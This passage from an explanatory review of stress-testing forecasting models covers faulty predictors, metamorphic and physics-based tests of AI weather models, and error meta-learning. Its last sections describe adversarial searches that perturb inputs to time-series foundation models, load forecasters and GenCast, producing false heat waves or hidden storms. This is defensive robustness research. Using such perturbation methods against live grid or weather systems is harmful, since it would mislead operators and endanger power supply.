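The design of BoundEx may explain the result for misalignment. BoundEx calculates the gate only from the outside predictors, without using the target. A demand forecast that arrives six hours late still looks like a normal demand forecast, so the gate has little to react to. Ordinary training also doesn't train the gate to close during a fault, since the training data contain no faults. Blanking supplies examples of missing predictors, but the gate was slightly more open in that test with blanking than without it (0.60 against 0.55). Hu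 and Ai conclude that blanking makes the adjustment milder, so it does little harm even when the gate is open.

Mixing in the history-only version helped BoundEx. On electricity prices with noise, its error was 81 percent above the yardstick with neither mixing nor blanking, 29 percent above with mixing alone, 26 percent above with blanking alone and 11 percent above with both. On the reservoir data, mixing alone cut the excess error from 166 percent to 2 percent.

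DAG with blanking still beat BoundEx with blanking under every fault in all three domains. This supports Hu and Ai's claim that a model doesn't need such a bound to withstand these faults. But DAG was also more accurate on clean data, so the result doesn't show that bounds are useless. Adding a gate to DAG would test this more directly.

### Models that train on bad predictors

In a November 2026 paper, Pütz and colleagues also added noise to outside predictors, but they retrained every model on the noisy data. Their test measures how well a model can adapt to a feed that is always poor, whereas testing a model without retraining it measures what happens when a good feed deteriorates.

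The linear example shows how much this matters. If the model trains on inaccurate weather forecasts, it learns a smaller temperature coefficient. The table gives the typical error in demand that results, assuming that errors in the weather forecast are unrelated to the true temperature:

| Typical error in weather forecast | Frozen model | Retrained model | No temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 50 MW | 49 MW | 200 MW |
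| 2 degrees | 100 MW | 89 MW | 200 MW |
| 4 degrees | 200 MW | 141 MW | 200 MW |
| 8 degrees | 400 MW | 179 MW | 200 MW |

The retrained model never does worse than the model without temperature, because it can lower the temperature coefficient as far as necessary. The frozen model can do worse because its coefficient is fixed.

Both studies include TimeXer. After Pütz and colleagues retrained it, noise raised its MSE on the five electricity markets by an average of about 4 percent. In Hu and Ai's test of frozen models, the rise was about 64 percent. Retraining explains only part of the gap, because Pütz and colleagues also used noise half as large and added it only to future values. Still, their result doesn't show that a model trained on good forecasts can tolerate bad ones. SLiDE, the model Pütz and colleagues propose, kept the best average rank in their noise test, with an average rise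 in MSE of about 6 percent on the same markets.

Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UniCA*, asked whether a completely useless predictor does harm. UniCA is an add-on that lets existing foundation models use outside predictors. They added a series of pure random noise to each of their benchmark datasets and compared average errors, scaled so that repeating the last value scores 1:

| Foundation model | No outside predictors | Real predictors | Real predictors plus noise |
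|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt | 0.472 | 0.457 | 0.468 |
| TimesFM | 0.473 | 0.472 | 0.475 |

Han and colleagues describe this as strong resilience. The increases are small, but so were the gains from using real predictors. For Chronos-Bolt, one useless series removed almost three-quarters of the gain, and TimesFM ended up slightly worse than with no predictors. The test was also easier than one in which a predictor is useful in training and then fails, because the noise series was useless from the start and the add-on had a chance to learn to ignore it.

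### When is it better to drop a predictor?

A benchmark from October 2026 allows a direct comparison between dropping a doubtful predictor and using it. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, forecast California's electricity demand a day ahead, using temperatures and solar and wind generation. They added noise to the future values only at forecast time, so the models had no chance to adapt. A noise level of 1 corresponds to the typical error of a simple statistical model that forecasts the predictor from its own past. The table shows the MAE in megawatts:

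| Future values of predictors | Chronos-2 as released | Chronos-2 with extra training | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped (past values kept) | 604 | 567 | 698 |
| Perfect | 550 | 479 | 549 |
| Noise level 0.5 | 618 | 523 | 555 |
| Noise level 1 | 733 | 590 | 572 |
| Noise level 5 | 1,267 | 866 | 846 |

At a noise level of 0.5, Chronos-2 as released already does better without the future values. With extra training on the California data, its break-even point lies between 0.5 and 1, and for TimesNet it lies between 1 and 5. How good a weather forecast has to be therefore depends on the model and on how much the predictor helps when it is right. On data from New England, where the predictors included the grid operator's own demand forecast, perfect future values cut the released model's error from 497 to 266. At noise level 1 the error was 380, so using the noisy values was still clearly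 better than dropping them.

Whether to drop the predictors also depends on how often they are wrong. Suppose the California predictors are usually perfect but sometimes have noise at level 1. Using them lowers the error of the released version of Chronos-2 by 54 MW on a day when they are perfect and raises it by 129 MW on a day when they are noisy. Dropping them permanently therefore reduces the average error only if more than about 30 percent of days are noisy. At noise level 5, the threshold is about 8 percent. These thresholds may be too high for real weather forecasts, because Kaljevic and colleagues drew the noise independently for each value, so some of it may cancel out, while errors in real forecasts tend to persist for hours.

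Dropping the predictor only on bad days would be better, but the operator has to recognise those days, and bad data can look entirely normal. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) found that recorded weather did not improve forecasts for households in Erbil, Iraq. The probable main reason is that most of the weather record behaves like one year's data reused for other years. Every value suits the season, so a range check would not catch the error. In the linear example, a frozen model given another year's weather would typically be wrong by 50 × 4 × √2, or 283 MW, compared with 200 MW if given average weather.

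Unusual values can be correct and important. In the German price data that Pütz and colleagues used, 93 of 437 test days had at least one future value outside the range of the training data. On those days, SLiDE's MSE was 0.278, compared with 0.698 for SKOLR, a related model that cannot use future values. The comparison is rough because the models also differ in other ways, but a filter that dropped every out-of-range forecast would probably have made predictions for those days much worse. A safer check is to compare the weather service's recent forecasts with the temperatures that followed, and to drop the feed when its errors exceed the level at which it stops helping the model.

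## How can a forecast be judged when the altered input has no true outcome?

A tester can score a forecast against recorded outcomes only if the injected anomaly is a measurement fault. An invented heat wave has no true outcome, so the tester must check the forecast against something that must hold in any case, such as a law of physics or a relation between two forecasts.

Software testers call the lack of a true outcome the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of telling whether a program's output is correct. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common way to handle this problem called metamorphic testing, in which testers run a program on several related inputs and check that the outputs are related as they should be. Someone who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can still test a calculator by checking that it gives the same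 sine for π − 1.3.

Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues applied the idea to a program that predicts computer outages from measurements such as memory use (*Metamorphic Testing of a Deep Learning based Forecaster*, 2019). They wrote 19 relations. One requires that if the tester adds a constant to all the data and retrains the model, the forecast rises by about that constant. The relations exposed eight previously unknown problems in a program that had already been through normal validation. The researchers also put 44 bugs into a second version of the program, and the relations caught 29 of them.

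Retraining the model makes such tests noisy. In ten runs on identical data, one forecast varied from 33 to 83. Dwarakanath and colleagues treat a result outside the range 63.4 to 81.6 as a sign of a bug, but two of their ten unaltered runs fall outside it. This is because the range describes the uncertainty in the average of ten runs rather than the spread of individual runs. Keeping the trained model fixed between tests largely avoids this problem.

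A relation also has to suit the model. Another of the 19 relations adds a large constant to the test data only. If the forecast rises by exactly that constant, this counts as a bug, because the program must be using values from the test set to scale the data. Chronos-2 would fail this test because it rescales each window on purpose.

### A relation test for the demand model

Suppose the tester wants to see how the demand model responds at noon on 14 July to a heat wave that begins that afternoon. The tester raises the weather service's forecast temperatures for the next 24 hours and leaves the past data unchanged. Raising the past temperatures too would be a different test, because it would pair a hot week with the demand of a mild one.

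In a city with air conditioning, a hotter summer afternoon should not lower demand. These made-up results break that relation:

| Added to the coming temperatures | Forecast for 5 pm |
|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 5,000 MW |
| 3 degrees | 5,150 MW |
| 6 degrees | 5,310 MW |
| 9 degrees | 5,240 MW |

If the relation is true, at least one of the last two forecasts must be wrong, although the test can't tell which.

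A second relation is that changing the temperature for a later hour should have little effect on the forecast for earlier hours. For example, if the tester changes only tomorrow's 9 am temperature, the forecast for 5 pm today should hardly change. Some change is legitimate, since people may prepare for the weather they expect. A network that calculates all 24 hours at once from all its inputs may have nothing that enforces this relation.

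A bad model can easily pass. A model that ignores temperature satisfies both relations, so the tester also needs the earlier comparison with real days that differed in temperature. A model whose forecasts are 500 MW too high at every temperature also passes.

The relation may also be false. If factories close in extreme heat, demand could fall instead of rising. The tester can check past summers to see whether demand kept rising up to the hottest days on record, but for any hotter day the relation is an assumption.

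### Testing an AI weather model against theory

This approach suits weather forecasting because physicists know much about how the atmosphere responds to a disturbance. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) used that knowledge to test Pangu-Weather, an AI model trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017. ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

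They wanted every change in the forecast to come from the disturbance they injected, so they started from an average atmosphere and held it still. Write x̄ for the average state, such as the mean of all December-to-February weather, and N for one step of the model. Left alone, the model would move the average state by N(x̄) − x̄. Hakim and Masanam subtract this movement at every step:

next state = N(current state) − [N(x̄) − x̄] + f

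Here f is a steady push, which is zero in three of the four experiments. If the model would warm a location from 15.0 to 15.3 degrees in the first step, the researchers subtract 0.3 degrees there at every step, so the state never changes without a disturbance.

In the first experiment, f warmed part of the tropics by 0.1 degrees a day. Theory predicts a particular wind pattern near the heating and waves that travel towards the poles, and the model produced both. The waves were larger in the northern hemisphere, where it was winter and the winds guided such waves better.

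The second experiment added a trough, a region of low pressure several kilometres up, over the western North Pacific. Such troughs often precede storms. Within two days a storm formed at the surface east of the trough, and by day four the disturbance had spread to North America as a group of waves. In the average summer atmosphere, the storms were much weaker.

The third input was physically inconsistent. Hakim and Masanam lowered the height at which air pressure reaches 500 hPa, roughly half its value at sea level, by up to 100 metres in one area. They left wind, temperature and everything else at their averages. Outside the tropics, the Earth's rotation deflects the wind until it blows along the contours of such a low instead of straight into it, so the atmosphere should quickly restore that balance. They used three versions of the model, trained separately for steps of 1, 3 and 6 hours:

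| Time | Depth of the low | Wind caused by the low |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 m | None |
| 1 hour | 89 m | About 5 m/s, towards the centre |
| 3 hours | 74 m | Up to 10 m/s, turning clockwise |
| 6 hours | 58 m | Nearly along the contours |

The timing is about right, since the Earth's rotation takes about nine hours to turn a pendulum's swing by a quarter circle at this latitude. The wind turned more slowly at the equator, where there is no deflection.

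The last experiment placed a weak low-pressure system, the seed of a hurricane, in the tropical Atlantic. Seeds weaker than about 5 hPa did not intensify, while stronger ones grew rapidly. When Hakim and Masanam removed all moisture from the air, a strong seed no longer grew but died out, as it should, because hurricanes draw their energy from condensing water vapour.

The model could have failed these tests. Hakim and Masanam had expected a local disturbance to immediately change the forecast worldwide, since nothing in the training prevents that. The contrasts between winter and summer, moist and dry air, and strong and weak seeds are the best evidence, because a model that only produced typical-looking weather would be unlikely to get them right.

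Still, the standard for passing is loose. Hakim and Masanam chose the experiments subjectively and did not run a physics-based model for comparison, so the agreement is mostly qualitative. Theory suggests that very weak seeds should fail to develop, but it doesn't put the threshold at 5 hPa, and a threshold of 3 or 8 hPa would probably have been accepted too. They also built the trough and the hurricane seeds from statistical patterns in past weather, so these resemble disturbances in the training data. The unbalanced low is a harder test because it doesn't resemble those disturbances.

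*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) tests an input further from the training data. One experiment with AIFS, the AI model of the European weather centre (ECMWF), deleted all sea ice from the starting state and followed the forecast for two months. The ice correctly returned first in the hemisphere where it was winter, which was the Arctic for a February start and the Antarctic for an August start. Ice area also recovered faster than ice volume, as it does in physics-based models.

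The paper treats the ice's gradual return as a sign that the model wasn't just restoring it from traces in other variables. The gradual return is weaker evidence than the seasonal contrast, because the experiment also warmed the water by up to 2 degrees where the ice had been, which delays freezing. In another experiment, which used a version of the model without sea-ice variables, isolated swells crossed a calm ocean realistically, but the edge of the Antarctic ice ended up too far north.

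### Hurricane Florence with noise added

The test of FourCastNetv2 by Lizerbram and colleagues combines an input that has a true outcome with one that has none. They started the model from the weather of 13 September 2018, when Hurricane Florence was approaching the United States, and forecast the next 84 hours. Into each of 73 weather variables they injected random noise, independently at every grid point:

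noisy value = true value + random error with mean ±αμ and standard deviation βσ

Here μ and σ are the variable's mean and standard deviation. With α at zero, they did 30 runs at each noise level β of 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 35 and 50 percent. Since this noise imitates measurement error, they could compare the forecasts with the hurricane's real path.

The error in the storm's forecast path stayed low and stable up to 10 percent noise and grew from 20 percent onward. Even at 50 percent, the forecast storm moved in roughly the right direction. It was too weak at every noise level, including zero, so noise can't be the main cause, though a tester who had run only the noisy cases could easily have blamed the noise.

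Independent noise is an easy test because much of it cancels out, as in the demand model. Noise of 10 percent shrinks to 0.5 percent when averaged over a square of 20 by 20 grid points, about 500 km across. The results also come from only one storm and one starting time.

When Lizerbram and colleagues added a bias to the noise by setting α above zero, the forecasts became nonsense within a few steps. They suggest that the model's fixed standardisation may be responsible, because biased inputs are no longer centred on zero. But even the smallest bias they tried was very large. Suppose sea-level pressure averages 1,010 hPa with a standard deviation of 10 hPa. Noise of 2 percent is then typically 0.2 hPa, while a bias of 2 percent is about 20 hPa everywhere on Earth. The experiment therefore doesn't test biases as small as those a faulty instrument might produce.

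### Why a plausible forecast may be worthless

In their second experiment, Lizerbram and colleagues replaced the entire starting state with random numbers, scaled to each variable's usual range. After 84 hours, most of the forecast fields were smooth and looked like weather.

The starting state held no information about the weather on any day, so the forecast couldn't hold any either. Its realistic appearance came from what the model had learned in training. An operator whose data feed had failed completely could therefore receive normal-looking maps. Similarly, a demand model could turn a corrupted window into an ordinary daily curve with an evening peak.

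Error statistics can mislead here too. Lizerbram and colleagues compared forecasts from random starting conditions with the real weather, and the errors in sea-level pressure clustered around zero. A map showing typical pressures everywhere would give a similar result, because it is rarely far wrong at any one place.

Upper-atmosphere relative humidity formed smooth patterns but was negative in places, which is impossible. Surface pressure kept most of its original noise, while sea-level pressure became smooth. Surface pressure and sea-level pressure are the same over the ocean, so the two maps can't both be right.

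Checks for physically impossible output need no true outcome. *WP-MIP* (2026), a project that compares AI and physics-based weather models, calls them falsification and gives negative rainfall as an example. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) scores forecasts on subtler physical relations, such as the rule that the total mass of dry air should stay constant during a forecast. It calculates this mass by dividing surface pressure by gravity, subtracting the water vapour and adding up the result over the globe. Any steady rise or fall means that the model is creating or destroying air.

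Other relations hold only approximately. Real winds depart somewhat from the balance with pressure described above, especially in storms, so a forecast in perfect balance would be unrealistic. Kasteleyn and colleagues therefore measure how much further a forecast departs from balance than the reanalysis does.

They also offer a likely reason why the forecasts of Florence were too weak. Training on errors at each grid point penalises a misplaced storm twice, once where the storm was and again where the model put it, so a model can lower its expected error by forecasting a weaker, blurred storm.

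A forecast can satisfy all these relations and still be wrong; for example, a real weather map from the wrong date would satisfy them.

A more demanding test is whether correcting one variable improves the others. In *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026) ran four AI models for 30 days, until the forecasts had lost all accuracy. For the next 30 days, they replaced the forecast temperatures every six hours with temperatures from a reanalysis. Physics links temperature to pressure and wind, so the winds should also move closer to the truth. The researchers repeated the test with winds. By their measure, the effect on the variables they had not replaced was 52 percent for Prithvi WxC, 46 percent for Aurora, 43 percent for FourCastNet and 21 percent for GraphCast. The comparison is rough because Prithvi WxC used a different reanalysis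 from the others.

GraphCast became unstable when Diggikar and colleagues inserted correct temperatures at all 37 levels. Leaving out the top 11 levels solved the problem. Accurate data can seriously harm a forecast if they don't fit the rest of the model's state.

### Do tiny differences grow as they should?

Stress testers usually prefer a model whose forecast barely moves when the input changes slightly. In weather forecasting, theory requires some of that movement.

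In a simple chaotic system, small errors grow at the same rate whatever their size. If they double every two days, cutting the initial error to a thousandth adds about 20 days of useful forecasts, because the error needs about ten doublings to grow back. A second such cut adds another 20 days. Physics-based models indicate that in the atmosphere, very small errors grow much faster at first, mainly in thunderstorms and other rising moist air, and then spread to larger scales. Each further cut therefore gains less, and forecasts reach a limit at about two weeks. Researchers call this the butterfly effect.

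In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig tested whether six AI models reproduce the butterfly effect. They took five slightly different versions of the weather on 26 June 2021, shrank the differences to 0.1 percent of their normal size, and measured how quickly the forecasts separated. For comparison, they ran ICON, a physics-based model, on a grid fine enough to represent large thunderstorms.

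None of the AI models reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. One group showed no rapid early growth. The other did, but the growth came from numerical noise, and in some models it depended on whether they ran on an ordinary processor or a graphics processor. A test that measured only the speed of growth could have wrongly passed the second group.

Those models mostly give a single forecast for each input. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models that generate many possible forecasts. In all four, differences between forecasts spread to larger scales over time, as they should. The paper concludes that the models have trouble reproducing the rapid early growth at small scales. At a wavelength of about 400 km, however, only NeuralGCM-ENS provides evidence for this, because the differences between its forecasts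 started small and did not grow quickly. In the other three models, the differences were already about as large as they could get, so rapid growth could not be observed.

A model can fail this test and still forecast well. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the separately trained versions of Pangu-Weather. The version with 24-hour steps lacks the butterfly effect but gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version with 1-hour steps, tiny differences grow much more like they do in ICON, but the forecasts are useful for only 2.0 days.

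Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both results to the training data, which leave out small and fast processes. A model trained on such data can learn the average effect of thunderstorms on large-scale weather without reproducing the errors that grow within the storms. In a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, they trained 12 networks of the same design on data that varied in completeness. Tiny differences grew rapidly in the networks trained on the most complete data, but the forecast errors of these networks were about seven times those of the networks trained on the least complete data.

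They also trained a model to run backwards and predict past weather. Based on the physics, this should be practically impossible because small errors would grow very quickly. The model's predictions were useful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days ahead for the forward model. So a model can break a basic expectation about the atmosphere and still forecast well.

The standard of comparison is also questionable, because most knowledge of how tiny errors grow comes from flawed numerical models. Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that an AI model is not necessarily wrong when it disagrees with such a model. *The physics of AI weather models* (Craig, Selz and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that AI models solve physical equations that differ from the conventional ones.

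The missing effect may matter little for today's forecasts. Selz and Craig cite an estimate that the effect dominates only once errors in the starting data fall to about a tenth of their current size. Its absence matters more when interpreting a stress test. If a tiny input fault barely changes an AI weather forecast, the cause may be physics missing from the model, which may then make the weather look more predictable than it is.

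### Changing the process that generates the data

Most forecasting problems have no physics as well established as the atmosphere's. The August 2026 experiment on foundation models by Jander and colleagues avoids this difficulty by using artificial data. They write each series as

y = G(t; θ) + ε,

where G is a known rule, θ stands for its settings and ε is random noise. They change one setting, keep the noise sequence identical, and feed the new series to the frozen model. Then they calculate the same statistic, such as the wavelength, from the input and from the forecast. If the wavelength in the input goes from 25 to 50 steps, the wavelength in the forecast should too. They repeat this with 50 noise sequences for each setting.

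Jander and colleagues argue that corrupting recorded values can't replace this test. Corruption tests how bad data affects a model's forecasts, while their method can reveal biases in its forecasts even when the data is good.

This method requires an input that contains enough information to determine the right answer. On the series whose trend reverses at fixed intervals, Chronos-2 failed once the interval reached 50 steps, and TimesFM-2.5 failed once it reached 25. A 200-step window contains only about three reversals when the interval is 50 steps and seven when it is 25. Jander and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the length of the interval or the number of visible reversals caused the failures.

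Another pattern builds up to a threshold and then drops to zero. Under the published settings, the series rises by about 0.24 per step, so it would take 208 steps to reach a threshold of 50, but the model receives only 200. If the experiment used those settings, no forecaster could have worked out the threshold from those 200 steps, so the reported failures of TimesFM-2.5 at thresholds of 50 and above would be hard to interpret.

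Jander and colleagues also advise against both models for first-order autoregressions, partly because the forecasts collapse to nearly flat lines, but a nearly flat forecast can be correct for these series. With a coefficient of 0.6, the best possible forecast keeps only 8 percent of the latest value's distance from the mean after five steps. A tester who knows the rule that generates the series can calculate this best forecast and compare the model's forecast with it. The tester can also use the rule to generate as many true futures as needed, so ordinary error measures work again, though only for artificial series.

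## How can weaknesses be found that nobody thought to test?

Testing from a list of faults will miss any weakness not on the list, but software can search for others. MAST, a method from 2024, uses a model's past errors to learn which kinds of series it forecasts badly. An adversarial search starts from one input and automatically looks for the change, within set limits, that harms the forecast most.

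### Learning from a model's past errors

Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-learning and Data Augmentation for Stress Testing Forecasting Models*, built MAST around a second model that predicts when the forecasting model will make a large error. They tried it on 49,794 monthly series from three forecasting competitions. The forecasting model, made of boosted trees, uses 12 months of a series to forecast the next 12. MAST then takes four steps:

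1. Measure the forecasting model's error on each series, relative to the size of the values, and label the worst 10 percent as large errors.
2. Summarise the earlier part of each series in 42 numbers, called features. For example, "lumpiness" measures how much the variability changes from one stretch to another, and "spike" measures the influence of isolated extreme values.
3. Create artificial examples of large errors, because real ones are rare.
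4. Train the second model to estimate, from the features, the probability of a large error.

Nothing here injects a fault. The series differ naturally, and the second model learns which differences go with large errors.

A standard technique called SMOTE creates an artificial example by blending the features of two similar large-error series. If their values for one feature are 2 and 4, the artificial example might have 3. A variant called ADASYN creates more examples where large-error series are hard to tell from ordinary ones. The table shows how well the second model then ranked the series. The score, AUC, is the chance that a random large-error series gets a higher estimate than a random ordinary one, so guessing scores 0.5.

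| Artificial examples | M3 (1,428 series) | M4 (48,000 series) | Tourism (366 series) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.516 | 0.566 | 0.730 |
| SMOTE | 0.678 | 0.709 | 0.761 |
| ADASYN | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.787 |

A score of 0.73 is useful but modest. If the estimates follow bell curves of equal width in both groups, about 29 percent of the highest-scoring tenth of series would have large errors, compared with 10 percent of series picked at random. The test used a later year of the same series, so it doesn't show how well the warnings work for series new to the second model.

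The gain from artificial examples is surprisingly large. They are blends of real examples, so they add no new observations of the forecasting model, and M4 already supplies about 4,800 real large errors. The low scores without blending may therefore be due to a poorly tuned second model.

Inácio and colleagues explain a warning using Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features. Suppose the average estimated risk is 0.10. Knowing only a series' lumpiness raises it to 0.14, knowing only its spikes raises it to 0.24, and knowing both raises it to 0.30. Spikes add 0.14 if they are considered first and 0.16 if they are considered second, so their Shapley value is the average, 0.15. By the same calculation, lumpiness has a value of 0.05. On the M3 data, the most important feature was linearity, which describes the straight-line part of the trend. High linearity lowered the estimated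 risk.

*Mast* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 97,829 series and two more kinds of failure: high uncertainty, meaning an unusually wide prediction interval, and "hubris", meaning a large error with low stated uncertainty. Hubris is especially dangerous for a grid operator who sets spare generation by the width of the interval, because a narrow interval leaves the operator with too little when the forecast fails.

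*MASTFM* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2025), which presents the software, defines hubris as an error above one threshold combined with an uncertainty below the threshold for "high". If both thresholds are at the 80th percentile, four-fifths of all series count as having low uncertainty, and 16 percent would show hubris even if errors and uncertainty were unrelated. A tester looking for truly overconfident forecasts needs a stricter limit on uncertainty.

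Inácio and colleagues also report that creating whole artificial series generally works better than blending features. Another advantage is that a tester can run the forecasting model on an artificial series to see whether the error really is large, whereas a list of blended features may not match any possible series.

A warning from MAST doesn't prove that the forecasting model is at fault, since some series are hard for every model. In the *MASTFM* example, large errors were associated with low trend and low linearity, but series without a clear trend may simply be noisy. Comparing each error with that of a simple forecast, such as the value from the same month a year earlier, would help distinguish hard series from weak models.

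MAST also learns only from failures in its records, so if no thermometer in the data ever switched to Fahrenheit, it has no examples of the errors that causes. Testers can still use its results to design new tests. For example, if series with high "spike" values tend to have large errors, a tester can add spikes to series that have few and see whether the error rises.

A simpler option is to break down ordinary test results by conditions chosen in advance. *Modelradar* (Cerqueira et al., 2025) compared 24 forecasting methods this way. PatchTST was the most accurate overall, but classical methods, including exponential smoothing, were notably more robust when anomalies were present. This approach can reveal that a model handles anomalies poorly, but only if someone has already thought to include anomalies as a category.

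### Searching for the most harmful change

An adversarial search treats the input itself as something to optimise. Let x be a window of n readings, f the frozen model and δ the list of changes to the readings. The search looks for

the δ in S that maximises loss(f(x + δ), y),

where the loss is an error measure such as MSE, y is the series to compare the forecast with, and S is the set of allowed changes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, define S by two limits:

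- Number: ‖δ‖₀ ≤ rn, so at most a share r of the readings may change.
- Size: ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, so no reading may change by more than ε.

For a window of 168 hourly demand readings with r = 0.25 and ε = 100 MW, the search may change up to 42 readings by up to 100 MW each. Without such limits, the search's result would be useless, because replacing the whole window with nonsense would ruin almost any forecast.

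A tester with past data can use the true outcome as y. Zhang and colleagues use the model's clean forecast instead, because someone tampering with a live input would not know the true outcome. The search then finds the largest change in the forecast, which may not be the largest error. The search can also aim for a chosen false forecast, such as one with the trend reversed, by minimising the distance to it.

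A linear model shows why a search can find changes that do much more damage to a forecast than random noise does. Suppose the forecast depends on 100 readings, half with a coefficient of 0.1 and half with −0.1, and each reading may change by 50 MW. The worst change raises every reading in the first half and lowers every reading in the second, which moves the forecast by 100 × 0.1 × 50 = 500 MW. If the readings rise or fall at random instead, most of the effects cancel out, and the forecast typically moves by √100 × 0.1 × 50 = 50 MW. With n readings like these, the worst case is √n times the typical random effect.

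A tester can't read the worst change off a neural network's coefficients, but can search for it with the gradient if the model's parameters are available. The gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each reading. The tester repeatedly changes the readings by a small step in the direction that increases the loss, bringing any excessive change back within the limits after each step.

A tester who doesn't have the model's parameters can only submit inputs and look at the forecasts. The tester can try a change, keep it if the loss rises, and otherwise try the opposite change or move on. The tester can also estimate the slope of the loss for each reading by moving that reading slightly up and down, but this takes 256 queries for a window of 128 readings. One of the methods that Zhang and colleagues tested uses estimated slopes, and its limit of 500 queries was too low for two complete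 sets of estimates, which may be why it was the weakest method.

### Early work on electricity demand

Luo, Hong and Fang (2018), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, multiplied values in the recorded demand by random factors and compared four kinds of model on year-ahead forecasts. Support vector regression, which ignores small errors when fitting, was the most robust, closely followed by ordinary linear regression. All four did badly when the corruption was extensive. The first studies of manipulated demand data, including this one, did not search for the most damaging change or test a model that had already been trained.

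This test uses corrupted training data, as Luo, Hong and colleagues explain in *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting* (2022). They also report that later methods designed to resist such corruption still failed, especially when it affected more than 40 percent of the data. Bad training data can do lasting harm, whereas a bad live input usually stops affecting forecasts once it leaves the input window. For example, if half the training records are 20 percent too high, a model that learns average demand will forecast 10 percent too high even when all its later inputs are correct.

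In *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2019) altered live inputs to a trained model. The paper extended their earlier study of the same threat, *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019), to simulated power networks. Their recurrent network forecast Swiss demand, which ranged from about 6,500 to 9,500 MW, with an average error of 1.58 percent. They searched for changes to the temperature inputs alone that would distort the forecast. When changes were limited to 1°F, the forecast moved by more than 500 MW at some hours, and when the limit was 5°F, some errors exceeded 1,200 MW. A search that could only query the model did about as well as one that used its gradients.

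Chen and colleagues then simulated the consequences on a small standard test network over 122 days. When the search used the network's layout and could change temperatures by 5°F, the simulated operator had to cut off some customers on more than 100 of those days, compared with none when the forecasts were clean. The operator kept a reserve of 3 percent of forecast demand. For a forecast of 8,000 MW, that reserve is 240 MW, which is far too little if the forecast is 1,200 MW too low.

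### Six foundation models

Zhang and colleagues applied adversarial search to six foundation models on eight datasets, including records of electricity use, road traffic and births. Each model received 128 past readings. The table shows the degradation ratio, averaged over the datasets and 16 combinations of limits. The query-only search was the stronger of the two kinds they tried.

| Model | Search with gradients | Search with queries only |
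|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 34.1 | 3.2 |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 2.4 |
| TimeMoE | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Moirai | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Chronos | – | 1.4 |
| UniTS | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Chronos and TabPFN-TS have no results for gradient-based search because they sort values into bins. A tiny change usually leaves a value in the same bin, so the gradient can't guide the search.

TimesFM's high ratio comes from its large error under gradient search, not from an unusually low clean error. On solar power data, its clean error was 36 percent of average output, similar to UniTS's 42 percent. Gradient search raised TimesFM's error to roughly 18 times average output, but raised UniTS's to only 56 percent of average output.

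Zhang and colleagues conclude that the more accurate models are often more vulnerable, but their results, too, give little reason to think that accuracy itself makes a model fragile. TimesFM was both accurate and vulnerable, but UniTS was about as accurate on most datasets and much more resistant. TabPFN-TS had the highest error on clean data in seven of the eight datasets and was the second most vulnerable to query-only search.

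The search could also steer forecasts toward a chosen target. When it used gradients, it closed 58 to 80 percent of the gap between TimesFM's forecast and a target that scaled, flipped or tilted the whole forecast. Changing only part of a forecast was much harder, and for most models the attempt moved the forecast further from the target overall.

The changes were not always small, although Zhang and colleagues describe even "minimal" ones as harmful. The search could alter between a quarter and all of the readings. As written, the size limit is a multiple of the window's variance, so the changes it allows depend on the units. If demand has a standard deviation of 500 MW, a limit of a quarter of the variance would allow changes of 62,500 MW when demand is measured in megawatts, but only 0.0625 GW (62.5 MW) when it is measured in gigawatts. A limit in standard deviations would avoid this problem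 and make the results easier to interpret.

The latest readings had the most influence, which agrees with the arithmetic of autoregression and exponential smoothing. Zhang and colleagues identified the 25 readings in each window with the steepest slopes and found them concentrated near the end, so when the search could change only some readings, it changed the last ones. Moirai also had sensitive positions elsewhere, possibly because it processes readings in blocks. Slopes describe the effect of very small changes, so they don't prove that large changes to the latest readings always do the most harm.

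Lengthening the window from 128 to 512 readings improved accuracy on clean data, but when gradient search could alter half the readings, the error rose more than sevenfold. That comparison exaggerates the danger of long windows, because the search could alter 256 readings in the longer window and only 64 in the shorter one. To isolate the effect of window length, the tester should let the search alter the same number of readings in both.

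### False storms and heat waves

AI weather models have millions of inputs, which gives a search many more values to change. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) tested GenCast, a Google model that generates many possible forecasts. They chose 100 sites from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and paired each with a random date in 2022. They then searched for changes to the starting weather data that would make GenCast forecast extreme wind, heat or rain at the site two days later.

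On average, increasing the noise in the starting data by about 0.08 percent was enough to produce a false extreme for wind or temperature, and less than 0.05 percent was enough for rain. At 0.25 percent, the highest level allowed, the search could raise the forecast temperature by 24.6 degrees. It could also hide real events, and in one example it removed the heavy rain of Cyclone Amphan from the forecast for the region where the storm struck in 2020.

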